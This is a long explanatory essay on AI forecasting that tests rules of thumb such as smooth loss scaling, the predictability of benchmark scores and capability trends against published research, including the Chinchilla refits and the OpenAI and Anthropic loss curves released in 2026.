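# Rules of thumb in AI forecasting, tested against the historical record

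## What are the rules of thumb, and what would count as a test of one?

AI forecasting tries to predict what artificial intelligence will be able to do and when. Its methods have given very different answers. In 1999 the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated how many operations a second the human brain performs, combined the figure with the growth of computing power, and predicted human-level AI for 2029. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come in twenty years, extrapolated from their answers, and concluded that human-level AI would take a century or longer. Erdil (2025) recounts both cases in *What AI can currently do is not the story*. Forecasters now have years of measurements on successive models, and many condense them into a few rules of thumb, which are patterns that people rely on and repeat, usually without having tested them. Some of these patterns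 may come from the technology and others from the way people measured it, and nobody can tell which until someone states the rule precisely.

### Training and measuring a model

Most of the rules concern language models, which are programs that predict text. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training the model means adjusting them to improve its predictions, and running it means using it afterwards. Both take compute, which forecasters measure in arithmetic operations.

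Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this stage as the source of the intelligence that other methods then harness. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned a good score. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), explains that this second stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants.

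Loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. At nine tenths, the loss would be about 0.11. Researchers also call loss log-perplexity or cross-entropy. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan stresses, so a model can become much more useful while its pretraining loss stays the same.

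A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Since any one benchmark is too easy for some models and too hard for others, the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The nonprofit METR instead measures time horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

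### The six rules

The wording here is stricter than most forecasters would use, so that data could contradict it.

1. Loss falls smoothly with compute. Train models of increasing size by one recipe and fit a curve to the small ones: the curve gives the loss of the large ones to within a small error named beforehand. A large model well off the curve counts against the rule.
2. Benchmark scores follow. From a model's loss, or from the compute that went into it, a forecaster can work out its score on a named benchmark before anyone runs the test. Two models with equal loss and very different scores are a counterexample.
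3. Abilities appear suddenly. On some tasks models stay near zero over a wide range of sizes and then improve sharply, with no warning in the smaller models' results. The rule fails for a task if a finer metric shows the small models improving all along.
4. Progress over time is a straight line on the right scale. The best available model gains the same number of points every year, and a lasting change of slope breaks the rule.
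5. Unused hardware precedes jumps. When computing power piles up faster than AI systems use it, an advance worth many years of ordinary progress follows once somebody learns to use the surplus. Stockpiles without jumps count against this, and so do jumps without stockpiles.
6. Benchmarks saturate within a few years, and ever faster. Within, say, five years of publication the best models score so near the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates them, and newer benchmarks get there sooner than older ones did. Either half of the rule can fail alone.

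People use these rules in current arguments, often in looser form. When OpenAI's loss dropped steeply in 2026, the pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributed the drop to two years of stored-up research and a "compute overhang". The second explanation relies on the rule about unused hardware. The campaign site Globaia repeats the rule about saturation: "benchmarks designed to hold for a decade are falling in months".

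The straight-line rule applies only "on the right scale", and a forecaster can turn any steadily rising curve into a straight line by stretching the vertical axis. The rule can therefore be tested only if the forecaster fixes the scale in advance, and then it can fail. For example, Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before.

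### How smooth loss and sudden abilities can both hold

The claim that loss falls smoothly as models get larger seems to contradict the claim that abilities appear suddenly. If a larger model is predictably better, we might expect its abilities to be predictable too.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares how loss and performance on a specific task change with scale. Loss on a broad range of text fell along a nearly straight line, on logarithmic axes, across several orders of magnitude of compute, data and model size. Over a similar range, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, improved abruptly at adding three-digit numbers. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%.

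Both findings can be true because they concern different quantities. Loss is an average over all the text, and a single ability affects only a tiny part of it. Suppose that one token in ten thousand depends on knowing how to add, and that the probability a model gives the right digit rises from 5% to 95%. Its loss on those tokens drops from about 3 to about 0.05, but its average loss drops by only about 0.0003, too little to notice on the overall curve. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are far easier to predict than the temperature on a given day.

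The reconciliation assumes that the jumps are scattered across model sizes. If most abilities arrived at the same size, the average would jump too. It also shows only that the two rules are compatible, and whether abilities really do arrive suddenly is still disputed. In the GPT-3 figures, the model that scored 80% was thirteen times the size of the one that scored 8%, so the score could have risen gradually between those sizes. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) lists earlier work on both sides, including several papers that attribute the apparent unpredictability to the choice of metric.

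The rule that benchmark scores follow loss is more doubtful, because it requires particular tests to be predictable, not just the average. Ganguli and colleagues claim only that lower loss tends to go with better average performance across many tasks. Two years later, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) set out to explain why researchers could still predict pretraining loss well but specific abilities badly.

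### What a fair test needs

A test first requires a specific claim that someone made before looking at the data. For example, "some ability will appear suddenly" is nearly impossible to refute if the forecaster can choose the ability afterwards.

The claim also has to name its metric and its scale. METR's chart of time horizons has a logarithmic axis, so going from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much room as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and estimated how hard each task is for AI. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rises steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and a model that moves quickly through the lower range may have improved rather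 little. Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal distances on the chart mean equal progress, but they do not dispute the exponential growth it shows. METR also warns that its present tasks give unreliable readings above 16 hours, so nobody has checked whether the trend holds beyond that point.

The choice of data also matters, because a curve that passes close to the points used to draw it has not yet predicted anything. Suppose a forecaster has four yearly measurements of a time horizon, in minutes, and two candidate formulas. One is the exponential 4^t, where t is the year. The other is the S-curve 4^t / (1 + 4^t/450), which starts out the same way and levels off at 450 minutes.

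| Year | Measured | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 15.7 | 16 | 15.5 |
| 3 | 60 | 64 | 56 |
| 4 | – | 256 | 163 |
| 5 | – | 1,024 | 313 |
| 6 | – | 4,096 | 405 |

Both formulas fit all four measurements to within about 7%, and real measurements are often noisier than that. Three years later, one formula gives 68 hours and the other gives less than seven. Even a careful fit to the past data cannot determine which forecast is more accurate.

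In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and placed its turning point in June 2025. Their average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. They concede that this comparison is unfair, because METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon and they fitted the horizon itself, which gives the few longest horizons most of the weight. They also concede that they scored the curves on the same data they had fitted. A more elaborate version of their model, with separate S-curves for basic and reasoning ability, stays close to METR's projection until about July 2026 and then falls far below it. METR objects to such fits in general because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

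A test of a rule of thumb should fit it to early data and compare its predictions on later data with those of a naive baseline. An error of 10% means little without a baseline, since a straight line through the last few points might have done better. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* proposes a baseline for how long a trend will last that uses no knowledge of AI. It assumes that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If the present era of AI scaling is seven years old, this baseline puts the chance that it lasts at least two more years at 7/(7+2), or 78%. A forecast that the curve is about to flatten ought to beat that figure. The essay gives several cases in which forecasters repeatedly predicted a flattening too early, including official projections of solar power.

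Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) comes close to a model example of the whole procedure. Its researchers took eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early part of the record, scored it on everything later, added one more observation to the fitted part, and repeated. They chose six months as the main forecasting distance beforehand, and ran the comparison on four versions of the data to check whether the result depended on which models they counted. On most of the metrics, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which are trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The remaining weakness is that a forecaster at the start of 2024, before the first reasoning model, would have had little reason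 to propose that curve.

Last, the sample should not be selected by outcome. METR (2026) gives an example in a note on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The contest's records include only the ideas that worked, so they can't be used to estimate how often an idea works. The rule about saturation has the same problem if people mainly remember the benchmarks that saturated quickly. The list of abilities that people measure also changes over time. Erdil reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could and could not then do, and it omits programming, mathematics, question answering and image generation. A forecaster who extrapolated every ability in that table correctly would still have learned nothing about those four.

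### Progress by scale and progress by date

"Models are getting better" can mean that larger models are better than smaller ones from the same period (progress by scale) or that this year's best model is better than last year's (progress by date). GPT-3's addition scores show progress by scale, because one developer trained the models by much the same method and varied only their size. METR's chart shows progress by date, and the size, data, method and sometimes the developer change from one point to the next.

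Some rules, such as smooth loss and sudden abilities, are claims about scale, and others, such as the straight line and the saturation of benchmarks, are claims about dates. Evidence for one kind applies to the other only with further assumptions. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plotted OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models by date and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after it. This acceleration does not refute the rule that loss falls smoothly with compute. OpenAI may have moved faster along the same curve by spending more on compute, or moved to a better curve with new data and methods, and a plot against dates doesn't show which happened.

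If every tenfold increase in compute cuts loss by the same fraction, and compute grows at a constant rate, then loss also falls by a constant fraction each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that compute budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year, which means a tenfold increase roughly every 20 months. Much of the regularity in charts of AI progress over time could come from steady growth in spending, in which case it would end when the spending slowed.

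Methods have improved too. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated from more than 200 evaluations that the compute needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. They attributed more of the total improvement to growth in compute than to better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises the possibility that the two contributions are harder to separate, because some improvements in method may help only at large scale, and some of the gains that seem to come with time would then be due to growth in compute.

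A more direct way to separate the two is to hold compute fixed and vary only the year of the data and model designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each combination of yearly data collections and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and newer designs reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two multiply, the total reduction is about 44-fold in six years. The compute needed would then halve every 13 months, which is near the slow end of the range that Ho and colleagues give. The experiment used very small models, though, and Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of data matters less for large ones.

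Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between a model's scale and its release date. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, yet *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. The pattern held for years at OpenAI, where, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss despite being released almost three years apart. For models whose parameters anyone can download, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve…* (Ivanov) estimates that capability scores at a fixed loss still rise about half as fast as the best scores do. A newer model also doesn't have to use vastly more compute. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) includes a statement by Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, that most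 of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train.

A line through the best model at each date can also hide differences between developers. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), split the ECI frontier by developer and found that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor, but only in late 2025. The industry-wide line follows whichever company leads, so its slope can change when a different company takes the lead. Anyone testing the straight-line rule therefore has to specify whether they mean the industry-wide line or a particular developer's.

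## Does training loss fall smoothly as computing power grows?

The rule that loss falls smoothly goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which OpenAI published in January 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. As long as they divided the compute sensibly between a bigger model and more text, every tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%. Researchers call a formula fitted to such a trend a scaling law. Details such as the number of layers hardly affected the loss.

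The 2020 formula sets no minimum for the loss, so with enough compute the loss would approach zero. The model would then predict every word of every text with near certainty, which is impossible. Kaplan and McCandlish's team knew this and calculated that their compute and data curves would contradict each other at roughly a trillion parameters, so the law had to fail before that point.

It also included advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text. Given ten times the compute, a developer should make the model more than five times as large and use less than twice as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found this advice badly wrong. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion, each by a factor of about 3.2 for a tenfold increase in compute.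 To check, they trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on nearly five times as much text, and it did better on almost every task they tested.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the 2020 team's error to the way it lowered the learning rate during training. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the 2020 result and found other causes. The 2020 team had left the model's last layer out of its count of compute, used a warm-up phase that was too long for small models, and not adjusted the optimizer's settings to the size of the model. The curve was still smooth, because a training recipe that handicaps small models more than large ones also produces a smooth curve, but with the wrong slope.

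### The formula and its corrected constants

Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their runs in one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss per token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what people write. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the finite amount of text. The exponents a and b determine how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow.

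In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data for about 240 of the runs from a chart in the DeepMind paper and fitted the formula again. The published constants did not fit the points well, and the published confidence intervals were far too narrow. Intervals that tight would have required more than 600,000 runs, and DeepMind had probably made fewer than 500. These errors arose because the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best solution.

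The corrected constants are E = 1.817, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give a predicted loss of 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, they give 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132, or about 2.00. Gopher's predicted loss is higher because its smaller training set adds 0.057 relative to Chinchilla, while its larger size subtracts only 0.032.

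Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute is roughly 6 × N × D. For any budget one can then look for the N and D that give the lowest loss. The results, calculated with slightly more precise constants, are these:

| Compute (operations) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 9 billion | 184 billion | 2.141 | – |
| 10²³ | 29 billion | 566 billion | 2.032 | 0.109 |
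| 10²⁴ | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 1.960 | 0.072 |
| 10²⁵ | 312 billion | 5.3 trillion | 1.912 | 0.048 |
| 10²⁶ | 1 trillion | 16 trillion | 1.880 | 0.032 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss left above the floor, so each reduction is smaller than the one before. The last tenfold increase takes nine times as much compute as everything before it and raises the probability of the right token by about 3% on average. The formula gives a gap of the same size between Chinchilla and Gopher, yet Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

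The error in the constants matters most for large models. At 10²⁶ operations, the original constants give a loss of about 1.80, which is below the lowest loss possible under the corrected version. A forecaster who trusted the original constants in 2022 would have correctly predicted that loss falls smoothly but overestimated how far it could fall.

### Forecasts made in advance

These fits all describe completed training runs, but scaling laws also have a good record of predicting a run's loss in advance.

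GPT-3 was an early case. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) extended the curve of the 2020 scaling paper by two orders of magnitude of compute, and the new models' losses were close to it. OpenAI based GPT-3's design on the scaling law, which was a poor guide to building the model but still predicted its loss.

The best-known forecast is of GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI fitted a curve to the losses of small models trained by the same method, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). The curve was a floor plus a power of compute, the same form the formula above takes when N and D are always chosen optimally. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from it. Loss was measured on a large body of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. GPT-4's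 final loss fell almost exactly on the curve.

In the table, loss falls by 0.26 over a 10,000-fold range of compute, so a forecaster who expected no further improvement would have missed by a wide margin. A harder test would be to compare the prediction with another smooth curve that has a slightly different floor, but the GPT-4 report doesn't do this. OpenAI also didn't publish the predicted number beforehand, so outsiders saw the forecast and the result together, on one chart.

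A Chinese laboratory had similar success with a shorter extrapolation. In *DeepSeek LLM*, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2024) used small experiments to predict the loss of two models with up to 1,000 times the compute, and the results again fell close to the curve. They also found that the best division of compute between model size and amount of text depends on the quality of the text, so the constants are specific to a data set.

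These cases may overrepresent successes, since a developer whose large model missed its predicted loss would have had little reason to write about it. They show that the method can work over four orders of magnitude, but they don't establish how often it does.

### From one recipe to a sequence of models

A scaling law holds for one training recipe and one kind of data, so it does not cover a company's successive models, where each change of data, architecture or training method can shift the whole curve.

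Changes in training data make loss especially hard to interpret, because a model trained on text that resembles the test will have a lower loss on it without being better in general. In their experiment with yearly data collections and model designs, Patel and Han therefore compared models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss, and accepted the extra noise.

Developers also deliberately depart from the best division of compute, because a smaller model costs less to run. According to Patel and Han, frontier models are trained on up to 100 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text per parameter. At 10²⁵ operations, the formula gives a loss of 1.945 for a model with a tenth of the ideal parameters and ten times the ideal text, compared with 1.912 for the ideal proportions. An ideally proportioned model would reach 1.945 with less than a fifth of the compute. Two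 released models can therefore both fit the formula even if the one that used more compute has the higher loss.

The formula also assumes that the large training run works. In practice, training can become unstable or run out of memory as models grow, and Patel and Han argue that newer model designs were valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of compute usable. The formula assumes a supply of fresh text as well. If a developer filters the available text so strictly that the model has to train on the remainder dozens of times, the results are worse than with a larger, less strictly filtered collection. Patel and Han leave open whether text written by AI can extend the supply.

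### OpenAI's loss by date

Until November 2026 outsiders knew little about the loss of released models, because companies kept it secret. On November 22 Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, as part of a proposal that developers agree on safety limits defined partly by loss. The losses were measured on text from OpenAI's own code, as in the GPT-4 forecast.

The series falls very unevenly. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining gains resumed only with GPT-5.3, after a long flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and that the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 is very large. There is a further gap between GPT-6.2 and an unreleased internal model. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, gives some of the values: about 0.904 for GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, 0.902 for o3, and 0.876 for GPT-4.5.

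In METR's fit, loss falls by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after it, which means the average probability of the right token rose by about 2% a year before the break and about 17% a year after it. The fitted line falls by about 0.07 from the end of 2022 to the break, and nine months at the later rate lower it by another 0.12. Cotra and Denain left the internal model out of the fit, so its low loss did not produce the steeper slope.

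The size of the acceleration is less certain than its existence. At least seven of the 13 models came out before the break, so at most six points determine the later slope, and METR had to estimate the date of the break as well as the two slopes. METR has since given a range of roughly four to ten times faster, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news report.

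The 13 points are also not independent attempts to lower the loss. GPT-4o and o1 have the same value to three decimals, which suggests that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o's pretraining or something very close to it. Each such reuse adds a point to the flat stretch without any attempt to improve pretraining. GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, only matched the loss that GPT-4.5 had reached in early 2025, so part of the steep decline was a return to a level OpenAI had already reached with a larger model. A line through the record lows alone would fall faster before 2026 than METR's line does.

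### What could have changed in 2026

Steady growth in compute with an unchanged recipe cannot explain the break. In the table above, each equal multiplication of compute lowers loss by less than the one before, so loss would fall more and more slowly if a developer expanded compute at a constant rate. Either compute growth must have sped up, or the recipe or the measurement must have changed.

One candidate is a much larger increase in compute. How much larger depends on the floor for OpenAI's code, which nobody knows. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the unknown floor among the difficulties that Pachocki himself raised. Suppose that loss starts at 0.90 and falls by 0.12, and that the part above the floor shrinks with compute at the same rate as in the table. If the floor is 0.3, the drop takes about 3.5 times as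 much compute, which would be an ordinary year's expansion. If the floor is 0.7, it takes about 170 times as much, which would be implausible in nine months without better methods.

Better methods are another possible explanation. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally, says he or she thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. McCandlish's statement about Anthropic's training runs also suggests this, since he added that many of them used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as 机器之心 reports.

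The forum writer gw offers a less dramatic explanation, that the break reflects delayed progress. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it produced a model internally named Spud, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so OpenAI had time to scale up one or more times in between, using hardware that had been partly idle. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

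This account fits the dates well, and it would make a large difference to a forecast. If the 2026 models used up a two-year backlog of improvements, the slope of 0.156 a year should not last, whereas a lasting improvement in how OpenAI does research could sustain it. But the account was assembled after the fact, and its claim about the failed years relies on press reports and industry talk. Two years of progress at the old rate would also amount to only 0.044. To produce a drop of 0.12, the backlog must have held far more than the flat years suggest, which is possible if those years were flat because of the failure.

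The last possible explanation is that the shape of the graph is an artifact of measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used little test text. The test is also narrow, so if the newer models trained on more code in the style of OpenAI's own, their loss on this text would fall by more than their loss on text in general.

A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can also distort the loss figures. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for it. One tokenizer might cut a line of code into 25 tokens and another into 20. Two models that give the whole line the same probability, with a negative logarithm of 20, would then have losses of 0.8 and 1.0 per token. That gap is larger than the entire decline in OpenAI's series from 2022 to early 2026. If the new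 tokenizer produced longer tokens, the change masked some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and partly explains the flat stretch. This change can't explain the break, which came almost two years later, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

More data would narrow this list quickly. The most useful addition would be the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, which Raschka (2026) asks for in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. That graph would show whether the 2026 models lie on the old curve or below it. Measuring loss per character on a second body of text would test for the artifacts.

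### Anthropic's curve

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan, co-lead author of the 2020 scaling paper, answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. The curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model has a much lower loss than the others.

Anthropic's results give some evidence on whether the break was peculiar to OpenAI. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the earlier years while OpenAI's was nearly flat, as one would expect if OpenAI had a backlog and Anthropic did not. A milder acceleration at Anthropic would still need a separate explanation, but so much of it depends on the November model that it is too early to be sure the acceleration is real.

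Different companies' losses can't be meaningfully compared, because each company measures loss on its own code, and some code is more repetitive and thus easier to predict. Their tokenizers and training objectives may also differ. Larsen and colleagues mention models trained to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps, whose ordinary next-token loss could understate what they have learned. They also point out that a model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable but would have an infinite loss.

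Comparing slopes, the comparison oaoage considers permissible, is safer but not entirely safe. In the tokenizer example, the model with longer tokens has a 25% higher loss, and its improvements are also 25% larger. The ratio of a company's later slope to its own earlier slope stays the same when the units change, provided the company kept the same tokenizer throughout. But that ratio becomes very large when the earlier slope is close to zero, as OpenAI's was. Larsen and colleagues think an outside party could fairly easily build one shared test set for all the companies, which would remove the largest of these obstacles.

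### Had pretraining stopped paying off?

In late 2024 several news organizations reported that larger pretraining runs were disappointing the companies that paid for them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the people most associated with scaling, said that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued (Hu and Tong, 2024, *OpenAI and others seek new path to smarter AI as current methods hit limitations*, Reuters).

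That claim can mean that larger models had stopped reaching lower losses, which would contradict the scaling law. It can also mean that losses fell as predicted but the models were not useful enough to justify their cost, which is consistent with the law. The news coverage mostly did not distinguish between the two.

OpenAI's series counts against the stronger version. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was the one clear attempt in those years to train a larger model, and its loss was 0.028 below GPT-4o's. Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder, who had by then left the company, wrote at its release that each increase of 0.5 in the version number meant roughly ten times the pretraining compute. In the worked example, each tenfold increase in compute at the upper end of the table lowers loss by 0.03 to 0.05. GPT-4.5's drop is therefore about what we would expect if the scaling law still held,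 though the comparison is rough because the texts and tokenizers differ. A drop of this size is also too small for most users to notice. The models of 2026 then reached much lower losses.

In December 2025, "plateau" was a fair description of OpenAI's releases, since the company's figures put GPT-5.2 back at about the level of GPT-4. Raschka therefore goes a little too far in taking the series as confirmation that pretraining never plateaued and was only out of fashion while reinforcement learning got the attention. As a forecast, though, "plateau" was poor, because OpenAI had mostly failed to scale up during that period, so its releases didn't show what scaling up would do. Anthropic's loss kept falling over the same period.

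## Can benchmark scores be predicted from loss and computing power?

People care about a model's loss mainly as a guide to whether the next model will write working code or pass a medical exam. The second rule of thumb is that a forecaster can predict this from the loss, or from the compute used to reach it, before anyone runs the test. The evidence for this rule is much weaker than the evidence that loss falls smoothly.

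### From loss to score

The usual method has two steps. A scaling law turns the planned compute into a predicted loss, and a second curve, fitted to smaller models, turns that loss into a score. The second curve can't be a straight line, because scores level off near what guessing would earn and again near the maximum. Forecasters therefore often use a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

S = g + (m − g) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

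S is the score and L is the loss. g is the score from pure guessing, and m is the highest attainable score. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between g and m, and k determines how steep the curve is there. Each benchmark needs its own values of g, m, L₀ and k.

This example uses two invented curves for a test with four options per question, where guessing scores 25%. Curve A has k = 40 and L₀ = 2.00, and curve B has k = 20 and L₀ = 1.90.

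| Loss | Score on curve A | Score on curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | 25.2% | 25.5% |
| 2.10 | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| 2.05 | 33.9% | 28.6% |
| 2.00 | 62.5% | 33.9% |
| 1.95 | 91.1% | 45.2% |
| 1.90 | 98.7% | 62.5% |
| 1.85 | 99.8% | 79.8% |

Loss falls by 0.05 from each row to the next. On curve A, the fall from 2.05 to 2.00 adds almost 29 points, while the first and last falls in the table add about one point each. An error of only 0.01 in the predicted loss therefore puts the predicted score off by about 7.5 points in the middle of the curve, but by less than a tenth of a point at a loss of 2.15.

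Forecasters also have a hard time knowing which curve applies. Suppose the only models so far have losses of 2.15 and 2.10. Curves A and B predict nearly the same scores for them, and on a test of 1,000 questions luck alone shifts a score by more than a point, so a forecaster can't tell from the results which curve is right. At a loss of 2.00, the two predictions differ by almost 29 points. Getting from 2.10 to 2.00 takes only about twelve times the compute, according to the corrected scaling formula.

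In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) compared the two-step method, which predicts loss from compute and then score from loss, with a formula that predicts score directly from compute. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted each method to the smaller runs, then predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Predictions from the logistic two-step method were off by 4.7 points on average, compared with 1.5 for the direct formula. The direct formula is −log Q = A/C^α, where C is compute and Q is the score, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the predicted loss, which the second step magnifies.

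Even the direct formula's error varied by benchmark, from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The formula also requires models that already do better than guessing, since the team left out runs that scored less than five points above it. Its constants depend on the mixture of training data. When the team trained models on general web text alone, the same formula fitted eight of the benchmarks well with new constants, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance.

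### GPT-4's coding forecast

The best-known advance prediction of a score also did not use loss. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI recorded predictions of its results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python. It based them on models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one OpenAI charted, and almost as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

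OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation was far longer than Apple's, but OpenAI chose a target that was easier to predict. It kept only problems that every small model in the fit could solve at least once in many attempts, so the test excluded any ability that the small models lacked entirely.

OpenAI also predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which does not determine the average pass rate. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first problem and solves the second a quarter of the time. Their average logarithms are identical, but their average pass rates are 50% and 62.5%. The forecast was therefore not a prediction of GPT-4's published HumanEval score of 67%.

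OpenAI also described a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which the trend among smaller models would have led to a wrong prediction. It comes from a contest that collected tasks on which larger models do worse. Each question describes a bet and its outcome, and the model must judge whether the bet was worth taking. Suppose someone had a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $100, and won. The right answer is no, because the bet loses $80 on average. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the worked examples in the prompt include only bets that turned out as the odds suggested. A model that treats every winning bet as a good one can therefore get all the examples right and still fail the actual question. Earlier models did worse on this task as they grew, so extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed it.

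### How often single tasks follow a clean curve

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 scaling study by Gadre and colleagues. It found a clean relation between loss and score on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction, jumped, fluctuated heavily or showed no trend.

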